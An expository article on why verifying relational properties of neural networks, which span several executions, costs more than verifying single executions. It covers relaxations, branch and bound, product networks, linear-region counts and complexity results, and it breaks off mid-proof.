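# Why verifying properties of several neural network executions costs more than verifying one

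## Single-input verification and properties of several executions

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, including untested ones. Much of the field developed around adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. Testing can find such inputs but cannot show that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new attacks later defeated several defences that had looked successful when published.

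Most work on neural network verification is single-input verification, which analyses one run of the network at a time. Other requirements compare several runs. For example, a lender may want its model to treat similar applicants alike, which can't be checked from one applicant's result. Proving such a requirement usually takes more computation than proving a fact about one run, partly because there is more network to analyse. There is also a less obvious reason, and both depend on how verifiers handle a single run.

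### ReLU networks, activation patterns and linear regions

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. With $h^0 = x$ for the input, layer $l$ computes

$$z^l = W^l h^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad h^l = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^l),$$

where training has set the weights $W^l$ and biases $b^l$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ acts on each coordinate separately. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out. A neuron is active, or on, when its output is positive, and inactive, or off, when its output is zero.

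An activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the network computes one affine function $Tx + t$. A linear region is a set of inputs that share a pattern. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) shows that each linear region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides.

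A network with $N$ ReLUs has up to $2^N$ patterns, though many of them may match no input at all. Huchette and colleagues give an example with three neurons reading two inputs. Each neuron switches on or off along a line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, one short of the eight conceivable patterns. In general a single layer of $n$ neurons reading $d$ inputs has at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min(d,n)} \binom{n}{i}$$

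regions, which grows roughly like $n^d/d!$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. So the input dimension sits in the exponent. Depth adds its own growth: in another of their examples, layers of four ReLUs stacked $L$ deep produce $4^L$ regions on a single input running from 0 to 1. Checking the regions one by one is out of the question for most networks of practical size.

### Bounding the output over one region

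A single-input problem consists of a region $\mathcal{C}$ of inputs, typically all points within $\epsilon$ of a data point in each coordinate, and a quantity $f(x)$ that is positive when the output is acceptable. For a classifier, $f$ can be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats verification as minimising $f$ over $\mathcal{C}$. The property holds if the minimum is positive.

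Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has inputs $x_1 \in [-1,1]$ and $x_2 \in [0,1]$, two hidden neurons with $z_1 = 2x_1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 0.6. It holds, since the maximum of $y$ is 0. When $x_1 \le 0$, both neurons are off, and when $x_1 > 0$, the first neuron subtracts $2x_1$ while the second adds at most $x_1$. A verifier has to establish this automatically.

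The fastest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic. The verifier takes the range of each input, works out the lowest and highest value each weighted sum could reach, applies ReLU to both ends, and passes the resulting ranges to the next layer. On the toy network this gives $z_1 \in [-2, 2]$ and $z_2 \in [-2, 1]$, then $y \in [-2, 1]$. An upper bound of 1 does not prove the requirement. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons read the same $x_1$. Reaching $y = 1$ would require $x_1 = 1$ to maximize the second neuron and $x_1 \le 0$ to keep the first one off. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that bounds of this kind can be excessively conservative. Tjeng and colleagues add that loose bounds early in the network make later ones looser, so they start with intervals and use linear programming, which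 is slower but gives tighter bounds, only where a better bound could still help.

The bounds $[l, u]$ on a neuron's input determine its type. If $u \le 0$, the neuron is stably inactive and outputs zero throughout the region. If $l \ge 0$, it is stably active and outputs its input unchanged. If $l < 0 < u$, it is unstable, because the bounds do not determine its phase. The type depends on the computed bounds as well as the network, so a neuron that never switches phase over the region still counts as unstable if the bounds are too loose to rule out a switch.

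Stable neurons are linear and cause no trouble. For an unstable neuron with input $z$ and output $h$, the standard approach replaces the bent ReLU curve with three linear constraints, which Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, write as

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

This is the triangle relaxation. The points that satisfy it form a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, which contains the ReLU curve but also points off it. At $z = 0$, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows any output from 0 to $-lu/(u-l)$, so the relaxation is loosest when the bounds are wide on both sides of zero.

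Since every constraint is now linear, a linear programming solver can find the extreme output exactly for the relaxed problem. On the toy network the second neuron's upper line is $(z_2 + 2)/3$ and the relaxed maximum of $y$ comes out at $2/3$, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. That beats the interval bound of 1 and still misses 0.6. The relaxation error is the gap between the relaxed bound and the true extreme, here $2/3$. (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same phrase for the area between the lines and the ReLU curve, which is where the gap comes from.)

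Linear programs take a lot of computation to solve on large networks. CROWN is the usual example of a family of methods that need less. These methods keep the upper line, replace the two lower sides with one line $h \ge \alpha z$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and carry linear bounds backwards from the output to the input. According to Wang and colleagues, they can run orders of magnitude faster than linear programming, mostly because they are well suited to graphics processors.

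All these methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property. A relaxation contains everything the network can do, so a bound that holds for the relaxation also holds for the network. The methods are also incomplete, because they can fail to prove a true property, as the linear program did just now. A complete verifier will, given enough time, either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues observe that complete verifiers also leave some questions open under a time limit, though users can get more answers by waiting longer.

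### Exact answers for one region

One route to completeness is to encode the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable neuron Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable $a$ and require

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

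Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so the number of binary variables equals the number of unstable neurons, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) states.

The exact encoding becomes the triangle relaxation when each $a$ may take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. The third constraint then gives $a \ge h/u$ and the fourth gives $a \le (z - l - h)/(-l)$. A suitable $a$ exists exactly when the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which rearranges to $h \le u(z-l)/(u-l)$, the sloping side of the triangle.

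Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the bounds matter on a classifier of handwritten digits, trained for robustness, with perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel. With bounds computed over just the perturbed versions of each image, the main optimisation took 0.08 seconds on average and explored about two nodes of the search tree. When they instead computed the bounds over all valid images and imposed the perturbation limit only afterwards, the averages rose to 56 seconds and about 650 nodes for the same network and questions. This is only one classifier, but a 700-fold slowdown is large. It suggests difficulty for properties that range over a network's entire domain, because the wide bounds are the natural starting point there. They also found that a large share of ReLUs are stable over small regions, which let the method handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

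The other route is branch and bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which credits Bunel and colleagues with successfully applying the method to neural networks, describes two alternating steps. The bounding step computes a lower bound on $f$ over the current region. If the bound is positive, the region is verified. If the step finds an actual input with negative $f$, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise, the branching step picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with $z \ge 0$ and one with $z < 0$, so that the neuron is linear in each. One can also split the input region instead, but this works poorly when the input has many dimensions.

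Suppose the verifier splits the toy network's first neuron. Where $x_1 \le 0$, the second neuron's input cannot exceed 0, so both neurons are off and $y = 0$. Where $x_1 \ge 0$, the bounds on $z_2$ shrink to $[-1, 1]$ and the triangle gives $y \le 1/2$. Both bounds are below 0.6, so two cases complete the proof. If the requirement were $y \le 0$, the second case would need another split, for a total of three cases. Splitting the second neuron first would settle that stricter requirement in two cases.

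Real verifiers must make the same choice at every step, and a poor order can multiply the work. Swisa and Katz trained a policy to choose the splits and tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The policy reduced average verification time by 6% to 56%, depending on the setting and the standard rule used for comparison. Even with a good order, the tree can still have $2^m$ leaves in the worst case, where $m$ is the number of unstable neurons.

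Branch and bound is complete because the splitting must stop. When no unstable neuron remains, each leaf is a linear problem. Wang and colleagues add that the bounding method must account for the split constraints. Plain bound propagation ignores some of them, so it can fail to detect that no input produces a given combination of phases, and the search can end without an answer. Their method accounts for these constraints by adding an adjustable multiplier for each split.

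### Properties of k executions

Everything so far concerned one input and one output. A k-execution property, also called a relational property, is a statement about every allowed tuple of $k$ inputs and the $k$ outputs that one network $N$ gives them. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, define it by two conditions $\Phi$ and $\Psi$:

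$$\forall x_1, \dots, x_k:\quad \Phi(x_1, \dots, x_k) \;\Rightarrow\; \Psi\big(N(x_1), \dots, N(x_k)\big).$$

The input relation $\Phi$ determines which tuples are allowed, and the output relation $\Psi$ states what must hold of their outputs. With $k = 1$ this is single-input verification again. Several properties in the literature fit the definition:

- Global robustness ($k = 2$) requires that any two inputs in the domain at most $\epsilon$ apart have outputs at most $\delta$ apart.
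- Monotonicity ($k = 2$) requires that if two inputs agree except that one chosen feature is larger in the second, a chosen output is no smaller in the second.
- Individual fairness ($k = 2$), in the version of Khedr and Shoukry, requires the same class for any two people whose features each differ by no more than a set tolerance.
- Injectivity ($k = 2$) requires that two different inputs never give the same output, which matters, as *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes, wherever an application has to invert the network.
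- The common-perturbation property (any $k$) requires that no single perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$, added to all of $k$ fixed inputs, makes the network misclassify every one of them.

Ordinary local robustness is missing from this list because it has $k = 1$. As Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, local robustness starts from a fixed data point whose class is known, so one run on a nearby input is enough to reveal a violation. Global robustness has no fixed point, so a single output can't be judged right or wrong on its own, and a counterexample requires a pair. They also let $\Psi$ refer to the inputs, which Lipschitz continuity needs because it limits the change in output to a constant times the change in input.

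Global robustness for a classifier requires a careful choice of $\Psi$. If the definition demands the same class for every pair of nearby inputs, the network must give the same class everywhere, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other, as Boetius and Leue point out. The definition with $\delta$ avoids this by letting scores change gradually. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires equal classes only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs, so pairs of uncertain inputs near a decision boundary don't count as violations.

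Separate single-input proofs can sometimes replace a proof about $k$ executions. If the network withstands every small perturbation of one image, no common perturbation can fool it on that image and others together. Banerjee and Singh describe the case where this fails. One perturbation fools the network on a first image and a different one fools it on a second, but no single perturbation does both. The property that no common perturbation fools the network on both images then holds, but both single-input claims are false, so separate analysis cannot prove the property.

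The properties also differ in their relation dimension $D$, which is the dimension of the set of allowed input tuples. Two free inputs with $d$ features each give $D = 2d$. Requiring them to be within $\epsilon$ of each other does not lower $D$, because the pair can still move a little in every direction. When a common perturbation is applied to fixed images, only the perturbation varies, so $D = d$ however many images there are. A fairness property that lets two people differ only in $s$ sensitive features gives $D = d + s$ if the features are continuous.

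### The product network

A verifier built for one input can check a property of $k$ executions if the $k$ runs are first combined into one. This technique comes from computer security research. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, used it to prove that programs do not leak secrets, which is a property of two runs of the same program. They composed the program with a copy of itself under renamed variables, which reduced the problem to checking an ordinary safety property of one larger program.

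Khedr and Shoukry carry this over to neural networks. Their product network takes the concatenated pair $(x, x')$ as its input and runs two copies of $N$ side by side. Each layer has the weights and biases

$$\begin{bmatrix} W^l & 0 \\ 0 & W^l \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} b^l \\ b^l \end{bmatrix}.$$

The zero blocks keep the two copies from affecting each other. An extra output layer compares their results, using ReLUs to compute absolute values through the identity $|a| = \max(a, 0) + \max(-a, 0)$. The input relation becomes an ordinary constraint on the longer input, and an existing complete verifier can search for a violating pair. For general $k$, the construction uses $k$ copies, so the verifier must analyse $k$ times as many neurons.

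In software verification, the arrangement of a program's copies can decide whether a proof is manageable. Farzan and Vandikas (2019), in *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification*, discuss how to prove that $(a+b)c = ac + bc$ using three copies of a program that multiplies by repeated addition. If the copies run one after another, the proof needs the fact that the first has computed $(a+b)c$, which is nonlinear and hard for automated tools to handle. If the first copy instead advances in step with the other two, the proof needs only the linear fact that its running total equals the sum of theirs. A verifier for a product network has a similar choice, since it can bound each copy separately or relate matching neurons across the copies as it goes.

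### A one-neuron example

The smallest interesting case is a single neuron, $N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, on the domain $[-1, 1]$. The input relation allows any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $|x - x'| \le 0.1$. The property is that their outputs also differ by at most 0.1, which is global robustness with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, $k = 2$ and $D = 2$. This property holds because the outputs never differ by more than the inputs do. If both inputs are positive, the two differences are equal, and if neither is positive, both outputs are zero. If only $x$ is positive, the outputs differ by $x$, which is no more than $|x - x'|$. The outputs for 0.5 and 0.6 differ by exactly 0.1, so no smaller bound holds.

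## How extra copies add unstable neurons and cases

In the one-neuron example, checking global robustness involves more cases than checking robustness around a single input because the input range is wider and the network runs twice. To check local robustness around the input 0.5, a verifier lets $x$ range over $[0.4, 0.6]$. The neuron is on throughout that range, so it is stable and there is one case. If $x$ can be anything in $[-1, 1]$, the neuron is unstable and there are two cases, although the network still runs only once. Global robustness adds a second execution with its own copy of the neuron, which makes two unstable neurons and four cases. All four can occur. For example, the inputs 0.05 and −0.05 are within 0.1 of each other and leave one copy on and the other off.

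The wider domain doubled the number of cases (the domain effect), and the extra copy doubled it again (the copy effect). Global robustness has both effects, which makes them easy to confuse, but some properties have only or mainly one. The common-perturbation property has a copy effect but little domain effect, because each of its $k$ copies is confined to a small region around its own image. A requirement that some output never exceed a limit anywhere in the domain has a domain effect but no copy effect, since $k = 1$. The 700-fold slowdown that Tjeng and colleagues measured also came from wide bounds alone, since they checked only one execution.

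### The copy effect

Suppose one copy of the network has $u$ unstable neurons. The product network then has $ku$, and the largest possible number of cases goes from $2^u$ to

$$2^{ku} = (2^u)^k.$$

With $u = 10$ unstable neurons per copy, one copy has at most 1,024 cases, two copies have about a million, and five have about $10^{15}$. Five separate single-input proofs would need at most 5,120 cases in total. The joint problem is so much larger because the property compares outputs, and whether one copy's output is allowed depends on the outputs of the others. In the worst case, the verifier therefore has to combine every case of one copy with every case of the rest.

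The exact mixed-integer encoding grows in the same way. Banerjee and Singh give a worst case of $O(k \cdot n_r)$ integer variables, where $n_r$ is the number of ReLUs in the network. This occurs when no ReLU is stable, and otherwise $ku$ variables are enough. The number of variables grows only linearly with $k$, but the time needed to solve the program can grow exponentially with that number.

Because the copies are identical, the verifier can avoid some of the work. If they all range over the same domain, it can compute each neuron's bounds once and reuse them, so the bounding work need not grow $k$-fold. If the property treats the executions alike, as global robustness does, swapping two inputs gives an equivalent case that the verifier can skip. For $k$ interchangeable copies, this reduces the number of cases by a factor of at most $k!$. For five copies that factor is 120, which makes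 little difference when there are $10^{15}$ cases.

### The domain effect

In global robustness, each copy of the network ranges over the whole input domain, however small $\epsilon$ is. The requirement that $x'$ lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$ excludes no input from either copy, because every input can be paired with itself. A neuron that switches phase somewhere in the domain is therefore unstable in both copies.

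Wider domains make more neurons unstable because they widen the bounds. If input $i$ ranges over an interval of length $s_i$, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ ranges over an interval of length $\sum_i |w_i| s_i$. The longer the interval, the more likely it is to contain zero. Wider bounds in one layer also widen the bounds in the next.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an early account of both causes in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their solver, Reluplex, derives bounds that fix as many ReLUs as possible before it splits into cases. It could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They attributed the difference mainly to the larger domain, which lets Reluplex eliminate fewer ReLUs, and added that encoding two copies doubles the variables and ReLUs. They did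 not measure the two effects separately, so the ranking is their judgement from working with the solver.

Nine years later, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported measurements that fit that ranking in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. They counted unstable ReLUs in global robustness problems while varying how many input dimensions they perturbed. They drew 45 random problems for each setting and also chose the perturbed dimensions at random. The total of 2,068 ReLUs is twice the 1,034 neurons in one of their networks, a handwritten-digit classifier. The last column below gives $2^m$, rounded to a power of ten, where $m$ is the mean number of unstable ReLUs.

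| Share of input dimensions perturbed | Mean unstable ReLUs, both copies | Share of all 2,068 | Upper bound on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 17.2 | 0.8% | $10^{5}$ |
| 0.25 | 36.0 | 1.7% | $10^{11}$ |
| 0.5 | 83.4 | 4.0% | $10^{25}$ |
| 1.0 | 406.2 | 19.6% | $10^{122}$ |

Every row has two copies, so the growth comes from the domain. The number of unstable ReLUs rises about 24-fold from the top row to the bottom, whereas going from one copy to two only doubles it. The number of perturbed dimensions grows only eightfold. Build-up through the layers probably explains part of the difference, although the experiment does not test this. The experiment uses one network, and even the last row covers only a small box around an image. A domain containing all valid images would very likely leave more ReLUs unstable.

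Widening the domain and adding a second copy each multiply the exponent in the number of cases, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the cases each is responsible for. Each adds much less to the exponent without the other. If widening the domain takes a copy from 10 unstable neurons to 100, a second copy raises the exponent by 100, compared with 10 on the smaller domain.

Katz and colleagues suggested a way around each effect. They proposed avoiding the second copy by comparing the outputs near a fixed input with the output at that input, which the verifier can compute in advance. The result holds only near the chosen inputs. They proposed shrinking the domain by cutting it into pieces and checking each one separately, preferably with many ReLUs fixed on each piece. The pieces have to overlap, because otherwise two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a cut would never appear in the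 same check. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of input variables. Halving the range of every variable gives 32 pieces for five variables and $2^{784}$ for an image of 784 pixels.

### Why $2^{ku}$ is only an upper bound

Some combinations of phases cannot occur for any input. In the two-neuron network from Swisa and Katz, both neurons are off when $x_1 \le 0$ and the first is on otherwise, so the second is never on alone and only three of the four patterns can occur. Each added copy triples the number of patterns that can occur if the copies' inputs can vary independently, although the share of all combinations that can occur shrinks. Two copies have 9 possible patterns out of 16 combinations, and five copies have 243 out of 1,024.

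Counting linear regions gives a bound that takes such impossible patterns into account. For a network with $\ell$ layers, of which $\ell - 1$ are hidden, with at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the bound

$$O\big(n^{(\ell-1)d}\big).$$

The regions build up one layer at a time. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane in the $d$-dimensional input space, the counterpart of a line in the plane. The layer's $n$ hyperplanes cut the input space into $O(n^d)$ cells. Inside each cell the first layer is affine, so each second-layer neuron also switches along a hyperplane there, and the second layer cuts the cell into at most $O(n^d)$ smaller ones. Each further hidden layer multiplies the count by at most $O(n^d)$.

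The same construction gives a complete verifier. For each region, it stores the affine function the network computes there and the inequalities that describe the region. It then solves one linear program for each combination of region and output condition. The running time is the bound on the number of regions multiplied by a polynomial in the problem size.

Their formula covers one execution, but it extends to several. A region of the product network is a choice of one region per copy. If one copy has $R$ regions and the $k$ inputs are free, every choice is possible and the product network has exactly $R^k$ regions, which is

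$$O\big(n^{(\ell-1)kd}\big)$$

for fixed $k$, $d$ and $\ell$.

A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons ($d = 2$, $n = 100$, $\ell = 2$) has about $10^4$ regions, ignoring constants, and five free copies of it have about $(10^4)^5 = 10^{20}$. The exact formula for a single layer gives at most 5,051 regions for one copy and about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ for five. At a million linear programs per second, a computer would check the regions of one copy in about five milliseconds and those of five copies in about 100,000 years. The bound $2^{ku}$ is far looser, allowing about $10^{150}$ cases for five copies if all 100 neurons are unstable in each.

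### Counting regions under an input relation

An input relation can bring the number down much further. Suppose the allowed tuples form a set of dimension $D$. One can then describe each tuple by $D$ free numbers, with the input of every copy an affine function of them. All $kn$ neurons in the first hidden layers now switch along hyperplanes in the same $D$-dimensional space, and the layer-by-layer argument gives at most

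$$O\big((kn)^{(\ell-1)D}\big)$$

regions. The number of copies has moved from the exponent to the base, and the exponent depends on the relation dimension.

A formalism from Boetius and Leue describes the allowed tuples by a small auxiliary network that generates them from a list of numbers, which makes $D$ easy to find. For global robustness, the list holds the $d$ coordinates of one input and the $d$ offsets that lead to the other, so $D = 2d$. Boetius and Leue also cover dependency fairness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every value of a sensitive category. If the category has $A$ values, the property needs $A$ copies, one per value. All the copies take their other features from the same person, so only $d - 1$ numbers vary, however large $A$ is.

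Suppose the category has five values and the network has two other inputs, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons as before. Each copy has a fixed category, so its neurons divide the plane of the other two inputs with up to 100 lines. If the five copies had independent inputs, each would have its own plane, and there would be up to $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of regions. Under dependency fairness, they share one plane, which their 500 lines divide into at most 125,251 regions. Adding a common perturbation to fixed images keeps $D$ low in the same way. The bound $2^{ku}$ does not reflect this difference, because 500 neurons can be unstable with or without the shared features.

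When the inputs are free, $D = kd$ and both region formulas apply. The one built from $R^k$ is better because each copy's hyperplanes involve only that copy's $d$ inputs. In the example with five free copies, it gives $10^{20}$, while the formula in $D$ gives about $10^{27}$. Neither formula accounts for closeness, which rules out pairs of regions that are far apart but does not lower $D$.

Region counts are most useful when a network has few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Ignoring constants, it has at most about $10^{51}$ regions, compared with $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, activation patterns. With two free copies, the figures become $10^{102}$ and $10^{181}$. For image classifiers, counting unstable neurons over a small input region gives a far lower figure than the region formula, which already gives $100^{784}$ for 784 pixels and a single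 hidden layer of 100 neurons.

All of these figures are upper limits on the number of cases. Branch and bound usually examines fewer, because it can settle a whole group of cases with a single bound. Fukuda and colleagues needed an average of about 116 subproblems for each two-copy ACAS Xu problem they settled by splitting, excluding problems their method didn't finish in time. Complexity theory addresses whether some method could avoid the exponential growth in every case.

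### Network sizes since 2017

Verifiers have handled larger networks since Katz and colleagues reported their limit of a few dozen nodes. The later results cover a different domain and give a different kind of answer, so comparing node counts alone overstates the progress.

Even local queries, which use one copy of the network and a small input region, could be slow in 2017. Katz and colleagues checked whether the outputs of one ACAS Xu network changed by no more than a set amount around each of five inputs. Most of the successful proofs took between 400 and 1,500 seconds on one machine, but one took 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours.

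In 2024, Athavale and colleagues checked global properties of classifiers with up to 50 neurons each by joining two copies of each classifier into a product network. They used Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise linear networks, and added an approximation of softmax, which turns scores into confidences. They trained the classifiers on four public datasets about credit risk, income, reoffending and law students. For three of these networks, they proved robustness at every confidence threshold above 0.5 that they tried, in 50 seconds or less per query. The credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 but none above 0.75.

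In their fairness results, verification time varied widely at one network size. Proofs for the credit network took about 10 seconds with gender as the sensitive attribute and 11 seconds with age. On the reoffending data with ethnicity as the attribute, Marabou found a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds. At 0.999 the property held, and the proof took 171 minutes, about 400 times as long. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds, but it has to rule out every case to prove that a property holds.

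Some of that work comes from how Athavale and colleagues set up the problem, rather than from the second copy. They ran a separate query for each class and replaced the sigmoid curve in their softmax approximation with 35 straight segments, which adds cases. Their method may also handle more than 50 neurons. They report that larger networks were no more accurate on these datasets, so they had little reason to train any. Banerjee and Singh consider exact mixed-integer encoding infeasible in practice for relational properties, even on small networks. Athavale and colleagues used a different kind of solver, but their results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for two copies of a network this small.

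In 2023, Boetius and Leue also thought that verifying global properties had become feasible, citing later work on global robustness and fairness. As a possible explanation, they suggest that practical networks may have far fewer activation patterns than the worst-case formulas allow. That would weaken both the copy effect and the domain effect, but they do not test the explanation.

Fukuda and colleagues tested much larger networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons. Their procedure, which unlike Marabou is incomplete, settled 50 of 156 problems on the largest network. Their input domains also differ greatly between benchmarks. For the 305-neuron ACAS Xu network, they took the input ranges from the original benchmark. For the image networks, they confined both inputs to a box around one seed image, with each pixel free to move by at most 12/256 of its full range. Both inputs vary, so the copy effect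 applies in full, but the domain is closer to that of a local robustness query. The step from a few dozen neurons to 9,518 is therefore not a 100-fold gain on the problem that Katz and colleagues described.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Fukuda and colleagues compared three convolutional networks with similar depth and layer structure. The one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has 4,862 neurons, about half as many as the 9,518-neuron digit classifier, but they found significantly more unstable ReLUs in it.

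## What complexity theory says about relational queries

The case counts so far apply to particular methods, whereas complexity theory gives evidence about how much time every method must take in the worst case. Its results concern the hardest possible networks, so they don't predict how long a verifier will take on a given trained network. They do help distinguish the work that a better algorithm might avoid from the work that it almost certainly can't.

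### Classes and hypotheses

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the running time grows with the problem's size $M$ in bits. For a relational query, $M$ covers the network's weights and the constraints in $\Phi$ and $\Psi$. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in time polynomial in $M$. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a property has a counterexample is usually in NP, because a description of the counterexample can serve as the certificate. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate, so deciding whether a property holds is usually in coNP.

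A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. CoNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of the complete problems would give one for all of them, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

Parameterised complexity describes running time in terms of both the instance size $M$ and a chosen parameter $p$, such as the input dimension. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time $f(p) \cdot M^{O(1)}$, however fast $f$ grows. A running time of $M^p$ does not meet this definition, because the exponent of $M$ grows with $p$. For $p = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$, $2^p M$ is about a million, while $M^p$ is $10^{30}$.

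The W-hierarchy is a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on. Each class contains the one before, and all of them contain the fixed-parameter tractable problems. Higher levels correspond to logical circuits with more layers of large AND and OR gates. A W[1]-hard problem is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable. The usual example is deciding whether a graph contains a clique of $q$ nodes, all joined to each other, with $q$ as the parameter.

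The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three literals each. It follows from the hypothesis that no algorithm finds $q$-cliques in a graph of $n$ nodes in time $\rho(q) \cdot n^{o(q)}$, for any function $\rho$. The hypothesis is useful because it gives lower bounds on running times, which the W-hierarchy alone doesn't.

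### Why the class is the same for any number of copies

Suppose $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are lists of linear constraints. A counterexample is a tuple of inputs that satisfies $\Phi$ and breaks at least one constraint in $\Psi$. A certificate lists the phase of every ReLU in all $k$ copies and the index of one broken constraint. Once the phases are fixed, each copy is affine and the phase choices are linear inequalities. $\Phi$ and the violation of the chosen constraint are also linear, so one linear program can decide whether any tuple satisfies all these conditions. The certificate needs one bit per ReLU per copy, plus the index, so its length is polynomial as long as $k$ is.

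*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives this argument for a single network, and it carries over to $k$ copies unchanged. Wurm guesses the phases instead of using a violating input as the certificate, because using the input would first require showing that some violating input has a short description.

The argument also covers output relations that combine linear constraints with "and" and "or". For the common-perturbation property, for example, the certificate also includes, for each image, a wrong class that outscores the correct one. Euclidean distances lead to nonlinear constraints, which Wurm's proof does not cover.

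Counterexample search is in NP for any polynomial number of network copies, so verification is in coNP. Verification is also coNP-hard, because single-input verification is coNP-complete and a property of $k$ executions can depend on only one of them. A query about two executions, or a thousand, is therefore coNP-complete as well.

The single-input problem is hard even for very simple networks. Earlier proofs used networks with either more outputs than inputs or an unlimited number of layers. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves hardness with only one hidden layer and one output, for every input region with a non-empty interior, however small. The proof starts with networks without biases. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so a network that is positive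 anywhere is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases then moves the origin to any chosen point of the region.

In that construction every neuron switches phase along a hyperplane through the chosen point, so every neuron is unstable no matter how small the region is. Small regions leave most neurons stable in the trained networks of the previous section, but this is not guaranteed for networks in general.

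Problems in the same complexity class can require different amounts of computation. Wurm reduces global robustness to equivalence of two networks, and equivalence to local robustness of a classifier around one point. A two-execution query thus becomes a single-input query on a network somewhat more than twice as large. Doubling the network's size does not change the complexity class, so single-execution and $k$-execution queries can both be coNP-complete even though the number of cases grows from $2^u$ to $2^{ku}$.

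### One neuron with many executions

All of the hardness in these results could come from the network. The single neuron $N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the earlier example can show whether the copies also add hardness. Its single-input queries are trivial because the function has only two linear pieces, and a verifier can check each with a linear program.

Now run the neuron on $k$ inputs that all depend on a shared list $z$ of $r$ free numbers:

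$$x_i = w_i \cdot z + b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

The vectors $w_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are part of the query. The property to prove is that a weighted sum of the outputs never exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^k c_i\, N(x_i) \le t.$$

Substituting the formula for $x_i$ turns the left-hand side into

$$\sum_{i=1}^k c_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + b_i).$$

This is the output of an ordinary network with $r$ inputs, one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and a single output, so $k$ executions of one neuron are equivalent to a single execution of that network.

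Whether such a network ever has a positive output is the positivity problem. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even when all biases are zero. That theorem is the only outside result the reduction needs, and the remaining steps are easy to check:

1. The translation takes polynomial time. It copies the weights of the given network into the query and sets $t = 0$, and $k$ is the number of hidden neurons.
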